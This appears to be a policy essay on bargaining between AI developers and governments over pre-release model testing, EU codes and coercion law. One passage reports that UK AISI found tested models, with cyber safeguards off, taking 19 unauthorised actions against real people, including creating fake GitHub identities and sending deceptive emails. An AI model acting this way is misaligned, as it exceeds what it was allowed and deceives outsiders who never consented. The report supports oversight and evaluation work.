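The order left most of the detail to a framework due by 1 August, which the largest developers also helped to shape. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Axios' later *Scoop* says that companies sent back "red lines", meaning marked-up changes. But Semafor reported on the morning of the 4 August briefing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the framework's details. The reports are compatible if the companies had edited a draft but not seen the final version.

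At the briefing, officials showed the companies the final text but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely on memory since. This suggests the companies have less leverage than is often supposed, because a company without a copy of the rules will find it hard to show that officials have broken them.

The framework's reported contents favour developers in some ways and burden them in others. It covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk. Nobody has clearly defined "state of the art" or "national-security risk", according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Developers would submit models when they are nearly ready for launch, which spares them repeated reviews of unfinished versions. But during the review, the model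 would stay in a high-security environment and the company would have to limit its own employees' access. That could be expensive for a developer that uses its newest model to write code and build the next one.

The final text also lacked a process for reporting incidents to the public. Developers benefit from that omission, but no report shows that they asked for it. Officials may have had their own reasons to keep incidents quiet.

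Vague definitions can help either side. A developer that wants to avoid review can decide that its model is not state of the art, while officials who want to review it can say that it is. Since June, companies have known what may follow if they disagree with officials. One source described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A large company with regular contacts in the White House can find out what officials mean before it commits to a launch date, but a start-up often cannot.

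That is the main complaint of smaller developers. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework, although Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that several smaller companies attended the meetings that day. Companies that publish their models' weights appear to fall outside the framework and so avoid the review. Some observers think this will help them catch up, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A few large developers therefore had the leverage over the text, and their smaller competitors may be worse off as a result.

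### Access to models

A government that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer to provide access and reduce the model's safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model could do without safeguards if it refuses dangerous requests. The government often also needs the company's engineers to explain how the system works and whether a strange result comes from the model or from the test. The developer decides whether to provide any of this, and it knows from its own tests where the problems are likely to be.

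UK AISI's work in July 2026 shows the value of such access. The institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with important cyber safeguards switched off and found that the models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Testers using the public versions might never have seen this behaviour. The tests also gave developers a fair reason for caution, because the institute had given the models internet access and their actions reached outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

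Before release, officials mostly depend on what the developer lets them see. The developer's control over information weakens after release, because anyone with an account can test a public model. The US government, for example, learned of the flaw in Fable 5 from Amazon, not from Anthropic.

British ministers announced in November 2023 that leading companies would let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to that, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and such tests later became routine. The companies had reasons to agree because the institute has expert staff and charges them nothing, and a good result reassures customers.

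In September 2026, developers were no longer the only ones deciding when UK AISI could test their new models. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to Politico reporting summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended it by saying that the companies were American and that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first.

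Anthropic appears to have complied. It launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for American organisations only, did not give it to UK AISI, and wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access abroad. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of a model's pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Yet UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. Either American agencies had finished with Astra in time, or officials did not apply the policy to every model, although they claimed to.

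Even without a ban, a rule that America goes first could shut Britain out. If American agencies take the full 30 days and the developer plans to release the model on day 31, the institute gets no time with it before release unless the developer postpones the launch. In May, a technology-industry source told Axios they worried that a long American review would keep allied countries from running their own tests.

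The United States gained the most from its intervention. It could now decide when an ally saw the models, although Britain's institute has far more money than CAISI. The developers lost some freedom, because using British testers now risked annoying the White House. But they may also have gained a bargaining advantage, because a company that doesn't want a second round of tests can tell the British government that the US government won't allow it. Schelling described how being unable to concede can strengthen a negotiator's position in this way. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI used the request like this.

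On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. The newspaper also said that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His statement only partly confirms the report, since the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

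Britain thus recovered its access by negotiating with another government, but this only left the companies free to grant access again. Narayan seemed aware of how little that guarantees. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology," he said, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

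### Refusing to sign the EU Code

The European Commission's code of practice would have been of little use if the largest developers had ignored it, so each could bargain over whether to sign. Independent experts wrote four versions between November 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. The developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, which the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised as privileged access.

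Meta openly used its signature as leverage. In February 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the draft's requirements unworkable and said Meta would not sign the code as it stood. Google also criticised the draft. The next version, in March, was shorter and less demanding in places. The drafters moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks to consider, and some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. Bloomberg reported in April that the US mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to object to the code.

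It looks as though developers agreed to sign in exchange for weaker terms, but the published drafts don't show why the terms changed. The final code also kept several terms that companies disliked. Developers of the riskiest models still have to bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and signatories accept limits on how they collect copyrighted material.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. The code went ahead without Meta, which must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

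The Commission could withstand a refusal because the Act allowed it to impose common rules itself if the code failed or proved inadequate. The developers were in the position of a polluter facing a likely law. The White House had no such rules to fall back on when it invited developers to join its own framework.

### Products kept out of Europe

A developer can also keep a product out of a country. The effect on customers and officials there is similar to that of a government-imposed delay, except that the company decides when it ends. The best-documented cases concern the European Union.

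| Product | Company's position | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, May 2023 | Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act | Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave |
| Google Bard, June 2023 | Google postponed its launch after the Irish privacy regulator said it lacked information | Bard reached the EU in July, with changes for privacy |
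| Meta's multimodal Llama models, July 2024 | Meta cited the unpredictability of European regulation | The licences for later versions excluded developers based in the EU |
| Apple Intelligence, June 2024 | Apple said EU competition rules could force it to weaken privacy and security | It reached European iPhones in April 2025 while the rules stayed in force |

Only Altman's remark was plainly a threat, since he tied OpenAI's departure to the content of a law that legislators were still writing. The threat was hard to believe because OpenAI would have lost all its European customers by leaving. OpenAI had lobbied against treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and the final Act did not do so, but it did give developers of those models new duties. Altman backed down long before legislators settled either point.

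Google's delay looks like legal caution, since the company launched after answering a regulator's questions and changing the product. Apple's case is more mixed. Apple's public complaints about the law put pressure on the Commission, but the company eventually launched without getting the law changed.

Meta's case is the hardest to classify because withholding models from Europe both protected it from legal risk and supported its lobbying. Meta was mainly worried about whether European privacy law allowed it to train models on Europeans' data, and a company that might be breaking the law has good reason to hold back. But in September 2024 it also organised an open letter in which dozens of companies and researchers warned that Europe would miss out on such models unless regulators made clearer and more consistent decisions on data.

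Meta could also afford to keep excluding Europeans, because it gives its Llama models away and so lost few direct sales. A company that sells subscriptions across Europe would mostly be bluffing if it threatened to withhold its models there.

### Before and after a model is ready

Developers may have more leverage while officials are writing the rules, and governments may have more once a model is ready for release. The events of May and June 2026 fit this pattern well. Developers and their allies got the review cut to 30 days, and ten days later the government shut down a finished product. The obsolescing bargain theory predicts the same shift.

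Governments can do well while rules are still being negotiated, at least when they can legislate. European legislators imposed duties on general-purpose models over the industry's objections, and the European Commission got most of the large developers to sign a code that some of them had attacked.

Developers can also have leverage over a government once they have finished a model it wants to use. Anthropic had completed Mythos by April 2026 and decided for itself who got it. CSIS describes federal agencies rushing to get the model, and the European Union spent weeks negotiating for access. But Anthropic's leverage had limits, as Kahn reported that the White House stopped it from giving Mythos to more companies.

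UK AISI's bargaining position is a clearer counter-example. It is weakest just before a model's release, because the developer is in a hurry and the institute cannot require a delay.

What each side needs from the other explains these cases better than timing does. A government does well when it only has to stop something and has the legal power to do so, as the Commerce Department did in June. A developer does well when the government needs it to do something, such as hand over a model, explain a test result or sign a code. In the United States, timing often fits this pattern, because officials writing rules ask for cooperation, while officials facing a launch can block it. Timing doesn't fit the pattern in Britain, because officials there have to ask for cooperation at every stage.

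This also limits what a government can gain by blocking a release. Export controls took Fable 5 off the market, but they could not make Anthropic's engineers explain the model or build a better safeguard. Officials needed the company's cooperation for that, which may be another reason they settled for less than they first demanded.

### Competition between developers

Governments can sometimes exploit competition between developers. When Anthropic left UK AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, could tell Parliament that his staff had tested OpenAI's Astra. Similarly, Meta's refusal to sign the European code mostly drew attention to Meta once OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed.

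Officials can also treat rival developers differently. Kahn reported that they examined the wider release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 less closely than that of Mythos, although GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and UK AISI. Any developer that expects unequal treatment has a reason to stay on good terms with the White House, even if all developers would be better off refusing together.

The companies were divided over the May order too. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary review, while Sacks and reportedly the heads of two rival developers opposed it. Despite the split, the opponents won the first round, because they needed to convince only one man to stop the order and the supporters could not counter a phone call they didn't know about. The split mattered more in the second round, when the White House needed evidence that companies would accept some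 kind of review and the larger developers supplied it.

Competition weakens developers most when a government wants something that any one of them can provide, such as a model to test or a first signature on a code, and much less when they want to block a rule. Developers can also act together when the terms suit them. Zuckerberg has said that the companies themselves drafted the White House Accord of September 2026. And every American developer can tell officials that delay will help China, which Trump gave as his reason for not signing in May.

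## When a request becomes coercion

Hard bargaining does not make an agreement unfair. A developer that gives way because a rival has a better model has no grounds for complaint against the rival. Critics of the June 2026 episodes accused officials of going beyond hard bargaining to coercion. Philosophers and judges disagree about where to draw the line between the two.

A developer may make a commitment under pressure even if no statute requires it. Under a stricter definition of "voluntary", a developer agrees freely if refusing would have left it no worse off than it was entitled to be. A company that accepts tests because officials could lawfully hold back its dangerous model agrees freely in this sense, even if it dislikes the choice, because it had no right to release the model untested.

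A concession is disproportionate if it does nothing to reduce the risk that gave officials a reason to step in, or if it burdens the developer far more than reducing that risk requires. Coerced terms can still be proportionate, as when officials without legal authority frighten a company into fixing a flaw it should have fixed anyway. A company hoping for government contracts may also concede far more than any safety concern justifies, even though nobody has threatened it.

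### Threats, offers and baselines

To threaten someone is to propose making them worse off if they refuse, and to make them an offer is to propose making them better off if they accept. Telling the two apart requires a baseline situation against which to measure "worse" and "better".

The modern debate about coercion builds on an account the philosopher Robert Nozick gave in 1969. According to *Coercive Wage Offers*, Nozick treated coercion as an attempt to make someone act by proposing to change the consequences of what they do. The proposal is a threat if it makes those consequences worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events. "Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's example, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what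 usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used the second comparison for this case, which makes the proposal a threat.

The ambiguity matters for AI releases. Before June 2026 the US government had never forced a widely available model off the market, so a warning that it might do so was a threat on either reading. But if officials held back every powerful model for the next two years, delay would become normal, and letting a model out on time would look like a favour. If the baseline were only what usually happens, a government could turn its threats into offers by carrying them out often enough.

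Alan Wertheimer avoided this problem in his book *Coercion* (1987) by using a moral baseline, under which a proposal is a threat if it would leave the target worse off than they have a right to be. He added that a threat coerces only if the target has no reasonable alternative to giving in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out that Wertheimer allowed for several baselines and thought the choice between them depends on what the coercion claim is about.

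Harry Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which compares the consequences of refusing with what would have happened if the other party had not intervened. *Coercion* (2026), a set of university course notes, explains why with the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they expected, but he has only made them a poorer offer.

### One request in three versions

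Suppose an official asks a developer to delay a release by two weeks. The table gives each account's conclusion for three versions of the request.

| The official has | Nozick: the expected course | Wertheimer: what the developer has a right to | Frankfurt: no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No power to punish a refusal | Request | Request | Request |
| (b) Lawful power to order the same delay | Threat, unless officials would have ordered the delay anyway | No threat if the evidence justifies an order | Threat |
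| (c) Power over an unrelated contract | Threat, if the developer expected to keep the contract | Threat, if the developer has a right to keep it or to compete on merit | Threat for an existing contract; a poorer offer for a new one |

In version (a), the developer loses nothing by refusing, so the request is not coercive under any of the accounts. Few real requests can be refused so safely. UK AISI's come close, but an American official with no powers may have a colleague at the Commerce Department who can send an export-control letter. The developer therefore has to consider what the whole government might do.

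The accounts disagree most about version (b). For Wertheimer, the answer depends on whether the evidence of danger is strong enough to justify an order. If it is, the developer has no right to release the model during those two weeks, and an informal request only saves both sides some paperwork. If it isn't, the official is threatening to misuse the power. Under Frankfurt's baseline, the request is a threat in either case, because the model would have come out on time if the official had done nothing, though a threat can be justified.

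*Governance by the Backdoor*, an article by the legal scholar Lars Noah on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argues that an agency that asks informally for something it could have ordered removes the procedural safeguards that come with an order. Even where the evidence is good, a developer with a right to written reasons and a chance to contest them loses both by agreeing to an informal request, and that loss also counts on a moral baseline.

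Version (c) is the hardest to defend. The contract has no bearing on whether the model is safe, so the official's reason for asking can't justify using the contract as pressure. Some doubt remains about contracts that the government has not yet awarded, since no company has a right to win one. But a bidder can fairly expect officials to judge its bid on price and quality, and an official who marks it down for an unrelated refusal denies it that treatment.

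A threat may still fail to coerce if its target has a reasonable alternative to complying. When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its last two restrictions on military use, the company could do without the contract and refused. By Wertheimer's test, it had a reasonable alternative, but a start-up with one large government customer might not have one.

These accounts all focus on how the target's situation changes. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* contrasts them with accounts that start from the coercer. Under that approach, one would first ask what power the official is using and for what purpose, and American courts ask something similar.

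### Informal pressure in American law

The leading American cases concern speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered objectionable for young readers. The notices mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer visited to see whether the distributor had complied. The commission could not punish anyone itself and said it was only giving advice. The Supreme Court held that the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats, so its compliance was not voluntary.

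The US Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator. It alleged that she had met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in 2018 and told them she would be less interested in technical violations of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. All nine justices held that the alleged conduct, if true, would violate the First Amendment.

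Vullo had made something close to an offer by proposing to overlook offences she could have pursued. The Court agreed with the federal government that the Constitution does not distinguish between "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other way". The NRA's insurance programmes were illegal, but this did not help Vullo, because an official may not use a valid law to punish someone's views. By the same logic, a real flaw in a model would not excuse officials who delayed its release because they disliked what its developer had said.

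Several appeals courts use four factors to separate persuasion from coercion: the official's words and tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the target took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned harmful consequences. The Supreme Court has called these factors helpful but not exhaustive. The July warning by Kessler, the export-control chief, to companies that stayed out of the voluntary review meets at least two of them, because he had direct authority and mentioned a consequence. The only evidence of how companies took the warning is his own account. A court could reasonably find that it was a threat. The argument for coercion is weaker in OpenAI's case, because nobody has reported that officials mentioned any consequence when they asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

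A target also has to prove that pressure caused the result, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) did not do. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Court ruled against them six to three because they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. Gluck (2024), in *Supreme Court Rules in Jawboning Case*, quotes the majority as saying the plaintiffs had shown no "concrete link" between their injuries and the officials' actions. The justices therefore never decided whether the pressure was unconstitutional, as FIRE's *Murthy v. Missouri* explains.

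A developer would find it easier to establish standing than the users in *Murthy* did, because officials deal with it directly. It could still struggle to prove that it gave in because of the pressure. OpenAI had its own safety reasons for a gradual release, and government lawyers would quote them. Customers whom officials kept out of the GPT-5.6 preview would be in almost the same position as the *Murthy* plaintiffs, because they would have to prove that the government, not OpenAI, had excluded them.

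The NRA's suit shows that a victory on principle may bring little. The justices left open whether Vullo had immunity from damages, and the appeals court dismissed the case in 2025, according to the online encyclopedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* forbid only threats that aim to punish or suppress speech. Neither case applies when an official pressures a car maker to recall a faulty brake, however crude the pressure.

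No court has settled whether releasing an AI model is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. That reasoning might cover a company that publishes its code, but it fits a model's weights less well, since people can't read them. The model's answers look more like speech, but in May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The government's best reply to a free speech claim is that it wants to control what a system can do, such as breaking into a hospital's network, whatever ideas it expresses.

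Retaliation is easier for the courts to deal with. If officials delayed a model because its developer's chief executive had criticised the president, it would not matter whether the model is speech, because the criticism plainly is. Vullo argued that she had regulated only business relationships, which express nothing, but the Court rejected this defence because the NRA alleged that she had targeted its speech. A California judge relied on Anthropic's free-speech rights when she struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations.

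The speech cases could protect a developer from punishment for its opinions, and perhaps from orders about what its model may say. But they would seldom help a developer that thinks officials demanded too much testing, too much computing power or too long a wait.

### Two tests from permit cases

American property law deals with excessive demands more directly. Local governments often attach conditions to building permits, and a landowner who needs a permit is in a similar position to an AI developer waiting to launch. The Supreme Court has set two tests for such conditions.

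The first test requires a connection between the condition and the harm the project would cause. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The commission worried that the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road, and agreed to a permit only if the couple let the public walk along their part of the beach. Letting people who were already on the beach walk further did nothing for the view from the road. The Court held that without such a connection, a condition amounts to "an out-and-out plan of extortion".

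*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a test of rough proportionality. A shop owner in Oregon wanted a bigger store and a paved car park. The city asked her to give up land beside a creek for flood control and a cycle path. Both demands were connected to the project, since paving increases runoff and a bigger shop attracts traffic. But the city had found only that the path could offset some of the traffic. The Court required the city to determine, for this particular project, that the demand roughly matched the project's effects, but it did not require a precise calculation.

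The Court extended both tests in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). A Florida agency had denied a landowner a permit after he refused to pay for work on public wetlands elsewhere. The justices ruled that the tests cover demands for money and apply even when the agency denies the permit because the owner refused.

These tests apply to AI models only by analogy, because the cases rest on the constitutional rule that the government must pay for private property it takes. The nearest precedent for a developer, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), is less favourable. The Court accepted that a pesticide company's trade secrets can be property, but held that the government could require the company to submit safety data to register its product, provided the company knew the terms in advance. In *Nollan*, the Court distinguished that case by saying that building on one's own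 land is a right and not a government benefit. Releasing a model needs no licence in the United States, so in that respect it is more like building a house than registering a pesticide. No court has applied the permit tests to an AI release.

A fair request should be connected to the harm the government wants to prevent, and this standard works well for a promise of early access. Suppose a developer agrees to give officials a model with strong hacking skills 30 days before its first release, with the safeguards reduced. Criminals might use the model to attack computer systems. The promise is connected to that harm because officials can test what the model can do and agencies have time to fix weaknesses.

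Whether the promise is proportionate depends on its details. If the tests take ten days, officials need a separate reason for the other 20, such as giving agencies time to repair their systems. If those 20 days postponed a release worth 10% of Anthropic's sales in May 2026, they would delay almost $260 million of revenue. The promise would also be too broad if it covered every future model, including ones with no unusual hacking ability. Under *Dolan*, officials would have to make a finding for each model, and they have published none.

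Suppose officials offer an earlier release date if the developer drops its ban on using its models in autonomous weapons. No public evidence shows that officials have made this demand during a release review. It would fail the first test because lifting the ban would not make the release any safer for the public. Even a small demand would fail that test if it had nothing to do with the release's risk.

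Under *Koontz*, the tests also apply to demands that a developer refuses, such as the officials' opening demand in June for safeguards that nobody could bypass. That demand was clearly connected to the danger, but it was disproportionate if no safeguard can meet that standard.

The tests are weak when officials describe the harm very broadly, because almost any demand has some connection to "national security", including a demand to drop limits on military use. The tests work only if officials have to identify a specific danger before they state their terms.

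### The dispute over informal threats

The best-known name for extracting concessions through threats is Lars Noah's "administrative arm-twisting". *The Little Agency That Could* (Noah 2008) describes how an agency threatens to impose a penalty or withhold a benefit so that a company will "voluntarily" do something the agency could not order. Noah's main example is the FDA, which had no power to order recalls of most products but got them by threatening lawsuits and bad publicity. For years the FDA also told government buyers to stop dealing with drug companies that had received a warning letter, which is close to version (c). Courts usually refused to hear challenges to the letters because the agency had not yet made a final decision.

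Noah argues that licensing gives an agency even more leverage. Procter & Gamble spent more than $200 million over nearly 25 years on olestra, a fat substitute. The FDA approved it in 1996, days before the company's patents were due to expire, on condition that the company carry out further studies. The company had promised these studies in a letter less than a week before the approval appeared, and the regulation did not require them. This is a clear case of hold-up, and the approaching patent expiry added to the pressure, although studying a new food ingredient after it goes on sale is a sensible precaution. The studies would probably pass both permit tests, but Noah objects that Congress had not given the agency power to require them.

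Companies rarely challenge government pressure. Noah cites a magazine report in which 84% of firms surveyed had held back potentially legitimate complaints against the FDA for fear of retaliation. The survey doesn't show whether the FDA actually retaliated, and a member of Congress who looked at five alleged cases of retaliation called the claims premature.

Some of the FDA's bargains were closer to offers. In 1992 it introduced faster approval for drugs against AIDS and other serious illnesses, for companies that accepted conditions Congress had not authorised. Companies that objected could still use the ordinary procedure. The executive order of June 2026 is similar on paper, since a developer can decline the review and release its model as before. Kessler's testimony made that ordinary route less safe, which made the invitation more like a threat.

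Tim Wu, also a law professor, disagreed with Noah. In *Agency Threats* (2011), he argued that threats are best justified when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, and much harder to justify in settled industries. A formal rule made too early may lock a mistake into law for years, while an agency that does nothing leaves the public without a say as companies establish their practices. A threat is quick, and officials can withdraw it if they are wrong. Wu also listed uses he considered presumptively abusive, such as getting around explicit limits set by Congress.

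Frontier AI meets Wu's condition about as well as any industry could. A leading model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks, so a rule that took two years to write would describe systems that were no longer in use.

Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, replied that Wu had offered a false choice. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or use emergency procedures to make a rule. Brito also doubted that threats are as mild as Wu supposed. Agencies would have no reason to make threats that companies could safely ignore, and if companies obey, the agency's mistakes do as much harm as mistakes in a rule. In an example Brito took from Wu, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission told internet providers in a 2004 speech to respect four "Internet Freedoms", without making any rule. The commission then investigated a small telephone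 company, which signed a settlement within a month and paid $15,000. Courts later found that the commission lacked authority over such matters.

Brito's alternative, investigating first and negotiating later, works less well for frontier models than for telephone companies. An inquiry needs information, and the developer holds the information about an unreleased model. Officials with no legal right to test the model can't investigate before they negotiate, because access is one of the things they are negotiating about. This is an argument for giving them that right by statute. Until they have it, Wu's case for threats is strongest when officials are seeking access.

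Wu's argument does not cover threats that companies can't understand. In a commentary on the June export controls, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, concluded that the affected company could not know the rules, adapt to them in time or see what legal authority officials had. It also said officials should have restricted other companies' models with similar capabilities. The need to act quickly might excuse officials for not publishing a rule, but not for setting an unexplained 90-minute deadline like the one Anthropic reported.

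A serious reply to critics of threats in general is that a government that can't credibly threaten anything will obtain only what companies already wished to do. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a research organisation on transatlantic policy, strongly criticised the June shutdown but accepted that voluntary frameworks may need "tools with real coercive weight". Bargaining theory supports this, since the most a company will concede to avoid a delay falls to zero when the chance of delay does. Without credible threats, the public would get good precautions from cautious companies and few from reckless ones, whose models most need them.

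The reply goes too far in one respect, because governments can also trade. UK AISI offers free expert testing, and other agencies can offer contracts or classified information about attackers. In return, companies may do things they would not otherwise have done. But a developer can turn down an offer whenever the burden of a precaution outweighs the benefit, and the most burdensome precautions are the ones where a government most needs some power to insist. That supports a lawful power to delay dangerous models, as in version (b), but not threats over unrelated contracts.

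## Rules that limit the power to delay

A lawful power to delay dangerous models also gives officials leverage over safe ones, unless something limits how they use it. The largest concession they can get by threatening a delay equals the chance of the delay multiplied by its daily cost and its length. Most of the proposed limits reduce one of these factors. For instance, a deadline shortens the delay, while a rule that treats rivals equally lowers the daily cost. Many of these limits also make it harder for officials to hold back a dangerous model.

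### Review clocks

A review clock is a fixed time limit on a government review, with a stated result when it expires. In the earlier example, a developer that faced a 50% chance of a 30-day delay costing $20 million a day would give up at most $300 million to avoid it. If a law capped the delay at 10 days, the most it would give up is:

0.5 × $20 million × 10 = $100 million

Shortening the limit can reduce officials' leverage even more steeply if the tests take 10 days regardless of what the company promises. Under a 30-day limit, officials can still offer to waive the other 20 days in return for promises. Under a 10-day limit, they have no days to waive, so threatening delay gives them no leverage, but evaluators can still finish the tests. The ideal limit would therefore be exactly as long as the tests.

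A deadline that is too short directly reduces safety. If the tests take 20 days and the law allows 10, officials have to decide before the tests are finished.

The law also has to settle what happens when the time limit expires. Under release by default, the developer can release the model on day 11 unless officials have issued an order against release. Officials then have to act to delay it further, which exposes their evidence to challenge. But this default also gives the developer some leverage, since it can hand over the model late, answer questions slowly and let the time run out. A sensible rule would start the clock only when evaluators have a working model with its safeguards reduced, and would pause it while they wait for the developer's answers.

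Under refusal by default, the model stays off the market if officials do nothing. That protects the public when evaluators have too much work, but it also makes the 10-day limit nearly useless to the developer, which has to request a new review on day 11 and may face the same demands again. Because the limit no longer caps the delay, the ceiling can return to $300 million or more.

Release by default is much easier to defend when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because officials can still limit the damage if they allow its release too early. Anthropic, for example, switched Fable 5 off within hours of receiving the June letter. But officials can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

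A time limit also has to cover every power that officials might use instead. The 30-day limit in the June 2026 order did not restrict the export-control letter that Anthropic received ten days later.

### Deadlines in drug approval

The best evidence on review deadlines comes from drug regulation. The FDA has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it, and for decades it faced no time limit. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted target times of six months for priority drugs and 12 months for the rest. After 1997, the 12-month target fell to 10 months. The agency had to meet the target for 90% of drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

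The median review time fell from 26.6 months for drugs approved between 1980 and the 1992 law to 9.9 months for those approved between a further law in 2012 and the end of 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024). The review clock can't account for all of this drop. The share of new drugs that went through at least one special programme or faster route rose from 49% to 74% between those two periods, and the FDA's drug centre more than doubled its staff between 1981 and 2005.

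Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, studied whether the speed made approved drugs less safe. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a comparison of drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if the FDA later added a "black box" warning, its strongest, or if the drug left the market for safety reasons. In the figures first published, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

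The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed "a whole bunch" of them. He posted his data online with a 151-page memo. His revised figures for 1993 to 2005 were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

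Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With numbers this small, another five errors in the FDA's favour would cut the gap from threefold to about twofold.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with more data and a different design. They first looked at the timing of approvals for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs, which had a six-month target, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the rate then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. No such peak existed before 1992. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the first deadline, and approvals in month 10 jumped once the deadline was moved to ten months. That shift is hard to explain except by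 the deadline.

Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs.

Reviewers may finish easy cases early, which would leave riskier drugs to be approved near the deadline even if no one rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, and by comparing the near-deadline drugs with drugs that took equally long before 1992. The link remained. They suspect that reviewers under pressure cut short the last stage of the work, when the agency settles warning labels and plans for managing risks. But the study is observational, and they accept that deadlines could do more good than harm if patients get useful drugs sooner.

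AI evaluators would face similar incentives. A missed deadline is immediately visible to everyone, while the harm from a weak test may appear months later or never. The FDA received funding along with its deadlines. It planned to spend $680 million on new drug reviews in 2008, about half of it from fees, whereas CAISI has $10 million a year. Without more staff, strict deadlines would probably lead a unit of CAISI's size to make faster but worse decisions. Fees could pay for the staff, but the testers would then depend on money from the companies they test.

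The FDA's deadlines for reviewing drugs also never forced it to approve anything. If a review runs late, the drug stays off the market, and reviewers have less reason to hurry because the review no longer counts towards the year's targets. An agency short of time can reject the application and leave the company to do more work.

### Deadlines in merger and investment review

Two other American deadlines apply to business deals, and in both cases the agency can usually get more time by asking the companies to accept a delay.

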